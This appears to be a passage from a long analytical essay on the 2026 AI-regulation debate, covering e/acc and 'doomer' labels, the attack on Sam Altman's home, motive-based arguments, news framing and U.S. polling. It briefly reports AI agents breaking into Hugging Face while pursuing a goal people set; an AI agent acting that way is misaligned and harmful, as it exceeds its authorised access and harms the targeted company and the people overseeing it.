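"Accelerationist" is the exception because a movement chose it for itself. Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", emerged online in 2022, and supporters, including Marc Andreessen, put the abbreviation in their social media profiles. They call their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists". "Accelerationist" also has an older meaning, which e/acc supporters may not want to be associated with. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, uses the term for white supremacists who attack people and infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society.

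"Fearmongering" describes what someone does, so it can apply to people on any side. Gebru and her colleagues used it in 2023 against a letter asking for a pause in AI development, and Sacks used it in 2025 against Anthropic. Both objected to stoking fear, but Gebru's group wanted regulation and Sacks didn't.

### The charge that warnings lead to violence

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had published an essay about AI causing human extinction that praised warriors willing to kill for their ideas, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). In December he had written on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, that it was "time to actually act".

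Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, collects the accusations that followed the attack on Sam Altman's home. Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's posts as evidence of a long radicalisation shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the dark view of humanity held by "the Doomers", although three years earlier Weiss-Blatt had put Altman, his own chief executive, at the top of her list of doomers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky's book. In a blog post, Altman himself first pointed to a critical article about him in *The New Yorker*, a link that Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) called unsubstantiated. He later regretted calling the article "incendiary". Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) reported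 that in the same post he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but accepted that anxiety about AI was justified.

An essay by Jordan Shatal, which The AI Daily Brief summarised, turned the accusation into a philosophical argument. If AI threatens everyone's life, Shatal asked, what moral framework permits you only to write articles? On this argument, a larger harm justifies more extreme action to prevent it. But even someone who judges acts only by their consequences needs a reason to think the act would work. Killing one executive would leave every laboratory running and discredit the people asking for laws. Yudkowsky's proposed air strikes differ because governments would carry them out to enforce an agreement, though a frightened reader might overlook the distinction.

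PauseAI condemned the attack. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years, had no role in the organisation and had received a warning from its moderators. The group said that using him to discredit peaceful campaigners was "as opportunistic as it is wrong", and argued that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no lawful way to act. That may be true in general, but this suspect had found a lawful group and allegedly carried out the attack anyway.

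Wright argues that writers aren't to blame for crimes they neither intended nor encouraged, but that it is still reasonable to ask whether their words made such crimes more likely. He speculates that the sight of rich people blocking regulation may have influenced Altman's attacker as much as Yudkowsky's arguments did. A week before that attack, someone made an armed attack on the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre, so people can be angry about AI without believing it will cause extinction.

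In this case, the suspect's own writings are good evidence that fear of extinction mattered. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to favour violence to stop AI. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to avoid apocalyptic language and keep to the facts. This is sensible advice about tone, but Hubinger's estimate would frighten people however calmly he gave it. The possibility that a listener will turn violent is a drawback of giving a warning and a reason to condemn violence along with it, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

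### When a speaker's interest matters

Logicians call it a circumstantial ad hominem when someone rejects a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, usually an interest in having people believe it. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the speaker is giving testimony or an argument. Someone who believes testimony is relying on the speaker's word, so the speaker's honesty and judgement are part of the evidence. But listeners can check the reasons in an argument for themselves, and a valid argument from true premises is equally good whatever the speaker's motives.

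An example with invented numbers shows how much an interest should count against testimony. Suppose you think some danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and that an executive would warn of a real danger 90 per cent of the time. If the danger isn't real, an executive with nothing to gain would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and one who profits from alarm would do so 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise your estimate to about 69 per cent if it comes from the executive with nothing to gain, but only to about 27 per cent if it comes from the one who profits.

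So the second warning is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. If an executive would give the warning 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, hearing it would leave your estimate of the probability of danger at 20 per cent, where it began. People who conclude that AI is safe because Anthropic profits from fear have a reason to give its warnings less weight, but no evidence that the warnings are false. Reassurance from people who sell chips is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

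Suspicion of a company's motives is most justified when its test results are secret. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model had found security holes in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders couldn't try the model, and the claim made the company's product look good, so a sceptic could reasonably mention Anthropic's interest. But Anthropic also gave the model to companies including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Google so that they could repair the holes. Confirmation from these companies would make the claim more credible, although Google is an investor in Anthropic. A published bug would be stronger evidence, because any competent programmer can check whether it is real. Anthropic's motives become less relevant as people have less need to take its word.

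An executive's self-interest matters much less when the executive cites public data. The Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI, so Amodei, who runs its main competitor, gains by drawing attention to it. But anyone who doubts his account can read the 91-page report by independent researchers, which Futrelle describes. Pointing to Amodei's motive doesn't refute the evidence of what the agents did. His motive is a better reason to doubt his forecast of a much larger attack within a year, because the forecast depends partly on his own judgement.

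Investors who criticise regulation should be judged the same way. Andreessen, whose firm invests in competitors of the leading laboratories, says that executives want a cartel. He can't observe their motives, and his investments are a reason for caution about the claim. He also argues that compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies, which anyone can test by checking the arithmetic and the exemptions in a particular bill.

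The investor Brad Gerstner is a harder case, because his firm has stakes worth billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI. On a podcast in April, he praised Anthropic for holding Mythos back and took this as proof that AI needs little new regulation. He was arguing against his own interest if regulation protects the leading companies, but for it if regulation burdens them. A critic therefore has to settle what the rules would do before saying which way his firm's stakes should bias him.

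Wright mentions Gerstner's shares but answers the argument without relying on them. Gerstner had agreed that releasing the model "would wreak havoc", and Wright replies that this is a reason not to leave the next such decision to whoever happens to run the next company.

According to Hong, Huang said in his September interview that the companies were really asking for relief from existing laws, not for more laws. People can check this claim in the same way. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver partly supports it, but he also asked for compulsory testing, which someone seeking only relief would not do.

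### When both accounts are true

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere and also stands to gain, a view that combines the prudence and protectionism accounts. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence against the other.

An executive whose company would gain from a rule may sincerely accept weak arguments for it because the conclusion is convenient. Proof of Amodei's sincerity would therefore not remove every reason to discount his judgement. Prudence and protectionism could also both be wrong explanations for a particular request, if an executive wants good publicity and supports a rule that does nothing for the company's market position.

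A rule's merits don't depend on its supporters' motives, but those motives matter when legislators have to take a company's word on, for example, how long a test must last or which models are too weak to need one. Knowing what a company stands to gain also helps legislators decide which clauses to read most carefully.

In the earlier example, a flat $5 million compliance cost took half the small company's revenue but hardly any of the large one's. Suppose that cost is the fee for a safety test, and the law instead charges each company 0.025 per cent of its revenue, with the government covering any shortfall. The small company then pays $2,500 and the large one still pays $5 million, and the same test protects the public equally well. A large company that cared only about safety would have no reason to prefer the flat fee, so lobbying for it would be evidence of protectionism. But the flat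 fee would be worse for competition even if nobody had lobbied for it.

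## How news organisations present calls to regulate or slow AI

Amodei's September essay is nearly 4,000 words long, and most people who heard about it probably read a news report or column instead. Their first impression of why he wrote it depended on which facts a journalist reported alongside his words.

### Eight pieces on the September call

The table below compares four news reports with four opinion pieces. The eight articles are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each approach was.

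Among the news reports, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) is the Associated Press story, and *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* appeared in Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Bond reported for NPR, the American public broadcaster. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* is a short item in The American Conservative, a right-leaning magazine that published one of the opinion pieces a month later. The other opinion pieces are Erick Erickson's column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Lennard's article in the left-wing Intercept, and Karpf's in Tech Policy Press.

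| Type | Source and headline | People quoted include | Motive attributed | Measures mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | ABC News (AP): "Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety" | Amodei, Altman, Musk, a former Anthropic researcher | Safety; notes that critics called earlier warnings hype, and that share offerings were coming | Evaluators, antitrust waivers, talks with authoritarian states |
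| News | Prothom Alo: "Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears over misuse" | Amodei, Altman, Coxon | Safety; notes the money at stake in staying ahead | The same, plus controls on chips |
| News | Bond (NPR): "AI CEOs call for industry slowdown" | Amodei, Coxon, Trump | Fear that AI is outrunning safety work | Evaluators, a joint slowdown |
| News | The American Conservative: "Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown" | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Prudence, in Amodei's words | Evaluators, in Altman's words |
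| Opinion | Townhall: "Against AI Regulatory Capture" | Amodei, Sacks | Protection from competitors | Evaluators, audits, transparency |
| Opinion | The American Conservative: "Dario Amodei's AI Cartel" | Amodei | Perhaps benevolent, but Anthropic would gain | Evaluators, regulation of frontier companies |
| Opinion | Lennard: "Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI" | An Anthropic employee | Distraction, whatever the executives believe | A slowdown, in general terms |
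| Opinion | Karpf: "Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei" | Amodei | Perhaps sincere, but Anthropic would gain | The three-part plan |

The news reports mostly give the executives' own reason for the call, while the columns concentrate on who would benefit. The American Conservative, for example, gave the prudence explanation in its September item and the protectionism explanation in its October column.

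The columnists looked harder for conflicts of interest, and some of what they found is useful. According to The American Conservative's column, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years, which bears directly on Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators. But columns can also be careless. Townhall's says that Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big investment round, but Jaan Tallinn did. It also treats it as significant that *The Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive about Jacob Coxon's resignation 18 minutes before he announced it. People who resign in protest often brief a newspaper first, so the timing shows only that Coxon wanted publicity.

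The Associated Press addressed the question of motive by placing facts side by side. A shorter version of its story, which seems to be earlier because it lacks Altman's and Musk's replies, mentioned that some critics had dismissed previous warnings as hype. The version on ABC News made the same point, then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, at valuations that might reach many hundreds of billions of dollars. The agency never wrote that the executives were trying to raise their share prices, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion. The story didn't name the critics or give evidence for or against their claim.

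In the longer version, the details of Amodei's plan begin in the twelfth paragraph. News agencies traditionally put the most important facts first so that editors can shorten a story from the end. An editor who did that here would have kept the warning about a swarm taking over the internet and cut the antitrust waiver, which critics most wanted to discuss.

Editors can also change what readers expect from a story without changing its text. The Indian site ETV Bharat ran AFP's report under a line about Coxon accusing American companies of risking lives. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* opened with almost the same sentences, but the line above its headline was about Trump: "'Very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns".

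Suspicion of the companies appeared in headlines on both sides of politics. In the liberal *Washington Monthly*, the summary above *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but promised a better way to organise safety talks. The summary above *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, the headline of *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026) gave "a scheme for control" as the alternative. That either/or wording leaves out a possibility Karpf allows for, that the alarm is genuine and the people raising it would also gain.

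### What researchers have counted

Eight articles can illustrate a difference between outlets, but measuring that difference requires a systematic content analysis, in which researchers collect many articles and classify them by fixed rules. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applies this method to English-language online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024.

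Researchers searched a database of world news for 40 terms connected with AI and managed to download 31,252 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out those that reported harm from AI, summarised each harm and put it into one of seven categories. This left 12,385 articles describing 36,793 harms. The researchers also classified 300 of the harms by hand, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs.

Economic, social and environmental harms were the most common category in American coverage, appearing in 37.3 per cent of the articles that reported any harm. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, appeared in 31.1 per cent, the lowest share among the six countries. Failures of AI systems, a category that includes both weak chatbot safeguards and human extinction, appeared in 20 per cent.

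For the United States alone, Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These are the results for the outlets rated furthest to the left and right:

| Harm reported | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
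| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

American outlets on both the left and the right raised concerns about discrimination. In Britain in 2018, by contrast, researchers found that left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination and privacy, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and national security. But the American outlets often described different wrongs. Those on the right complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured left-wing sources. Those on the left reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

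When covering AI failures, left-wing outlets tended to describe systems that were unreliable or easily fooled, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI powerful enough to escape control or wipe out humanity. This difference matters more for the dispute over regulation, because someone who mostly reads that AI doesn't work will find it easier to believe that talk of extinction is a distraction. The researchers support the contrast with examples rather than counts, so the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages.

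Political leaning also explains less than it appears to from the table. Outlets rated right of centre, but not far right, reported economic and environmental harms more than any other group, at 40.2 per cent. The far-right group supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few prolific sites could have strongly affected its results. The researchers could download only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers with many subscribers are probably underrepresented.

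The study classified harms, so it doesn't show how often journalists explain a call for regulation as prudence, protectionism or distraction. Birhane and colleagues counted reported tactics of regulatory capture in 100 articles, which doesn't show this either. To measure it, researchers would have to sample articles about such calls and record every motive mentioned, who alleged it and whether the reporter looked for evidence. Counting the word "doomer" would be easier, but researchers would have to separate reporters' own uses from quotations, and uses about AI from those about oil or climate.

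### Who supplies the news

The best-known figures on the sources used in news about AI come from "An Industry-Led Debate", by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford. It covers 760 articles that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as in universities and about six times as many as in government. Elon Musk appeared in roughly 12 per cent of the articles.

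American newspapers had a similar emphasis. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho studied AI coverage in five of them from 2009 to 2018 and found that business and technology were the main subjects, and that benefits came up more often than risks. Dutch business newspapers were more favourable to AI than the national papers, according to a 2020 study that Allaham and colleagues cite. All these findings come from before ChatGPT, when AI was mainly a business story and few politicians had views on it.

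Companies supply so much news partly because they make it easy to report. A journalist who wants to know how an audit rule would affect small developers has to find some, read the bill and talk to a lawyer, whereas a chief executive's essay is already written and includes quotable sentences. The communications scholar Oscar Gandy called such material an "information subsidy". The September call provided an unusually large amount of it. Amodei published the essay, and Altman and Musk reacted on X within hours, so a reporter could write a complete story on a Saturday without phoning anyone.

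This arrangement favours the prudence account on the first day, because the people making the request also explain it. Critics need time to reply. Townhall's column appeared six days after the essay, and The American Conservative's did not appear until October, when fewer people may have been following the story.

### Personalities, experts and unchecked motives

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote in Axios that the four biggest laboratories had "set aside years of feuds" in nine hours. The New York Sun also emphasised agreement between rivals in its headline, *Biggest AI Rivals Agree They Need To Pump Brakes*. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, Nolan's headline in Fortune was about Reid Hoffman rallying to the company and Amodei dragging the vice-president "into the fray". But Nolan (2026) led with a policy in *Anthropic grants outside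 evaluators permanent access to the company*, published on the day of Amodei's essay.

Agreement between rivals is newsworthy, and it is some evidence that the pacing plan does not favour Anthropic over OpenAI, since Altman would have had reason to object if it did. It is much weaker evidence against protectionism, because the leading companies could all gain while smaller ones lose. A story about famous rivals agreeing leaves little room for start-ups and open-weight developers, whose reactions would be more informative.

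Journalists also influence readers by how they describe the people they quote. In "Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism" (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised reporters for treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties. They also objected to reports that attributed a product's limitations to "skeptics", which made known weaknesses look like mere opinion. At the time, sceptics mostly doubted that AI worked as well as its makers claimed. In the present dispute, the word could describe Emily Bender, who thinks the technology is overrated, or Jensen Huang, who sells the chips it runs on and thinks it is safe. An executive who warns of danger is an expert on how the models behave but not necessarily on competition law, while an economist may understand competition law but not the models. Giving each person's job and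 financial interest would tell readers more than calling them a "sceptic" or an "expert".

Accusations about motives are especially awkward for reporters, who can't observe motives and so usually print the charge and the denial. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a remark that the investor Gavin Baker attributed to Amodei. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. Readers still couldn't tell whether Amodei had made the remark. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in 1972 that quoting both sides protects journalists from accusations of bias, whether or not it brings anyone nearer the truth. Fortune did go further on the policy, using its headline to counter Sacks's "DMV for AI" complaint with the checkable argument that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

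Some claims about motives are also easier to test than they look. On September 12 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". Bond reported that OpenAI was delaying an offering it had been aiming to make that year. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* added that OpenAI had already signalled that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year. If so, Altman gave up very little, and his announcement is poor evidence of sincerity. The article then guessed at his motive, calling the remark "doubtless a cheeky dig at his arch-rival", though the earlier timetable already gave readers enough reason to be cautious.

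### Whether the media spread an AI panic

In 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose definition of a doomer assumed bad faith, blamed the mass media for making doomerism mainstream. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI from the first months of that year and found many warnings of impending danger. In September 2026, in a recording played on Bond's programme, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", but he did not say that he meant journalists.

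Although companies presumably want good publicity, this charge is compatible with the finding that coverage follows industry if the industry changes its message. In 2018 companies were mostly announcing products, and reporters who followed them wrote about products. In May 2023 and September 2026, leaders of some of the same companies were warning of catastrophe, so that was what reporters covered. The most frightening words in the September reports came from people who had worked on the technology. For example, Prothom Alo's subheading "Kill us all" quoted Coxon.

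Editors still choose what to emphasise. Axios illustrated Berkowitz's article with a robot clutching its head, with spirals in its eyes. The Associated Press was more careful. It told readers that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" might make them sound too human, because the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set.

The six-country study gives little support to the charge of panic for the period between ChatGPT's release and late 2024, because doom did not dominate coverage as a whole. Only about 40 per cent of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded reported any harm. If that proportion also held in the United States, about 8 per cent of American articles on AI mentioned a failure of an AI system, and many of those failures were ordinary. However, an average over nearly three years could hide a few weeks of alarming headlines, such as those in spring 2023, and the study's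 right-wing outlets may have mentioned extinction more than others did.

The study ended almost two years before agents broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't cover this autumn, when alarming coverage was certainly easier to find. Researchers could compare dates to test whether the alarm started with journalists or the industry. If alarm in the news rose mainly after executives' statements, resignations and security incidents, reporters were following events, but if it rose in quiet weeks, they were adding alarm of their own. Even a large rise wouldn't prove panic, which means fear out of proportion to the danger, because an alarming story can also be accurate, as a front page about agents that hacked another company is.

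## What the public thinks of AI regulation and of the companies' motives

People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture usually want to turn others against the rules in question. Many Americans share this suspicion, but most of them still want the government to regulate AI.

On June 18 and 19, 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, 9 per cent thought they were mainly for the public's protection, 15 per cent thought both motives counted equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to think the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, at 53 per cent. Among respondents of all ages who had an opinion, nearly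 two thirds thought so.

The suspicious answer in Verasight's survey mentioned rules that "favor established players and block competition", which is the protectionism account. But someone who thought that companies propose weak rules to avoid strict ones would probably have chosen it too, because no other answer came closer to that view. The survey also had no answer for people who thought the companies were advertising. The 43 per cent is therefore a better measure of general suspicion than of belief in protectionism.

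People also attribute several motives to the companies when a poll allows more than one answer. In a poll of May 13–15, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, 78 per cent said they wanted to replace workers, and 71 per cent said they wanted scientific and medical advances. At least 49 per cent must therefore have said the companies wanted both power and scientific and medical advances.

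### Why suspicion and support go together

In Verasight's survey, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment and 11 per cent opposed it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 per cent supported a federal power to block the release of a risky system. Even if all the opponents of independent review were among the 43 per cent who suspected the companies, about three quarters of that suspicious group must have supported review. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the group must have supported the power to block.

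These opinions are easy to reconcile. A customer who suspects a restaurant of hiding a dirty kitchen wants more inspections, by an inspector the owner didn't choose. Independent review is attractive partly because people don't have to take a company's word. The charge of regulatory capture counts against regulation only for someone who also believes that the companies would control the regulator or that the rules would do little good.

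Public opinion is closer to Karpf's view that the companies shouldn't set the pace than to Sacks's opposition to a new regulator. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49 per cent chose the government and 15 per cent the companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans chose the government.

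People were less sure when asked about Anthropic in particular, during its dispute with the government over a new model. Thirty per cent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 per cent didn't know enough to say. Among Republicans, 38 per cent trusted the government more and 9 per cent trusted Anthropic more.

Verasight's results rule out the simplest version of the assumption, that someone who thinks companies propose rules for their own benefit will oppose regulation. Accusations of capture could still have an effect. Verasight asked interviewees for their views on regulation before it asked about motives, and it didn't tell them that any company had asked for the rules. Support might have been lower if it had. Randomised tests of messages are a better way to find out.

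### Pace and trust in autumn 2026

By late September the leaders of AI companies had publicly asked for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news about it, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Three other organisations polled Americans in the same fortnight. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports the CBS/YouGov poll, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the third, and the Egyptian news site El Balad gives that poll's full results on the pace of AI development.

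| Poll | Dates in September | Adults | Question on pace | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 (±2.5 points) | Whether to stop AI or slow it down | Slow down; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 (±3) | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 (±3.5) | What American AI companies should do | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, go faster 5% |
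| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 (±2.9) | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |

Quinnipiac's 30 per cent may be higher than CBS's "very few" because Quinnipiac's first option was to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". Someone could choose that conditional pause and still reject stopping AI altogether. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 55 per cent is lower than Quinnipiac's combined 77 per cent for stopping or slowing, partly because about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample were unsure or didn't answer. AP-NORC asked how fast AI was developing, not what anyone should do about it.

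AP-NORC found the clearest difference between the parties, with 76 per cent of Democrats thinking AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. It also reports that most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. CBS found that views of AI didn't closely follow party.

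Most Americans supported safety standards that could slow AI, even though they distrusted the company leaders calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac found that 3 per cent had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent had "not so much" and 45 per cent had none. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed this. So at least 60 per cent both distrusted the leaders and wanted the standards. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

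Most Americans were already worried about AI before September, and most didn't trust technology executives to regulate it. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 82 per cent of American voters didn't trust the executives to do so, and 72 per cent wanted to slow AI's development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent held this view in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. That is close to AP-NORC's September figure, although Pew let people answer that they weren't sure and 16 per cent did. The break-in and the executives' warnings may have made people more worried.

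### Opinion after hearing both sides

People who answer polls have often thought little about the subject, so their support for regulation might not survive a good argument against it. To address this, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people before asking their opinion. Between July 30 and August 7, 2025, it gave 1,202 American adults a description of several proposals and arguments for and against each. Experts on both sides had checked that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available.

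The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people convinced between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents. These included the claims that excessive caution would hurt innovation and that private companies could respond to risks faster than the government. The arguments for regulation, including that it is better to prevent serious harm than to react to it, convinced between 77 and 84 per cent.

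After reading arguments from both sides, 79 per cent favoured requiring such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats. Seventy-eight per cent favoured letting the government audit programs already in use. Only 21 per cent didn't favour the test, so at least 48 per cent of the sample must have found the most popular opposing argument convincing and favoured the test anyway. These people knew of the drawbacks and presumably thought the test was worthwhile despite them.

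This is better evidence of considered opinion than an ordinary poll, but it concerns AI used in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, not frontier models. All the participants also read both sides' arguments, so there is no way to tell how much either side's changed anyone's mind. The opposing arguments the programme reported were about innovation and speed, and an argument that the rules would protect large companies from small ones might have been more or less persuasive.

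### Whether trust or ideology predicts support

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who trust AI companies support regulation neither more nor less than people who don't. Those who trust the companies should support it more if suspicion of the companies made people oppose regulation, and less if suspicion mainly made people want protection. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with about 2,000 in each country. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and the American average was 5.4.

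The two political scientists also estimated how each characteristic was associated with support for regulation, holding the others constant. Trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology had no significant association with support. People who thought AI was risky supported regulation more, as did people who could answer three factual questions about AI. People who know more about AI have presumably heard more accusations against the companies, so the last result is slight evidence against the idea that such accusations reduce support.

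One reason for caution is that Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance, so they call it exploratory. They also held perceived risk constant, which would hide any effect distrust of companies has on support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous. Trust in technology firms is also a broader attitude than a belief about why firms propose rules. Someone may, for example, trust Google with their email but not with drafting a law.

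In a second part of the study, which comes closer to that question, each respondent chose between two invented proposals nine times. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Aiming at safety rather than innovation made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Having governments rather than firms develop the rules raised its chances by only about 3 points.

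Americans were among those who preferred proposals from governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred proposals from firms. But on average people rated even firms' proposals above the midpoint of the scale. So a rule's purpose seems to matter more to people than who wrote it, at least when the firm is anonymous. Who wrote it could matter more for a bill that people know came from Anthropic.

People can also support regulation while expecting the government to do too little of it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported in May that about two thirds of Americans had such doubts.

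### How wording changes the answers

The size of the majority for regulation depends heavily on the question. In August 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found 68 per cent support for government regulation to ensure public safety and 61 per cent for regulation to ensure economic stability. Verasight's 89 per cent was for a specific measure, and the poll had no "unsure" option. Its question about blocking a release also specified that the system had been found to be a risk, which makes opposing the measure sound reckless.

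A forced choice adds another influence, because the answer depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its results include these three choices:

| First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
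| A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% |

Although 63 per cent of voters prefer a ban to no regulation, only 21 per cent choose a ban when they can have safety standards instead, so campaigners on either side could truthfully cite a figure that supports them. The wording of the first choice also favoured the standards, which were meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The option of no regulation put all the responsibility on users, and few people would want to rely on users to prevent bioweapons.

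The same institute found that 57 per cent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative was one with safeguards. Navigator Research found a similar difference when it tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. The reply that called for protecting consumers and the environment did 40 points better than the one that called for slowing or stopping construction.

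Questions that mention China vary most. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos got a similar result in September 2026, with 73 per cent putting safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent American leadership.

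But in a March survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), only 43 per cent thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. Thirty-three per cent thought the bigger risk was strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead, and 23 per cent weren't sure. This question linked "strict" regulation to a specific danger, while Fox asked whether people favoured being careful, which hardly anyone opposes. The Napolitan wording is closer to the choice that Trump and Sacks describe. Even so, more Republicans (48 per cent) than Democrats (42 per cent) thought limited regulation was the bigger risk.

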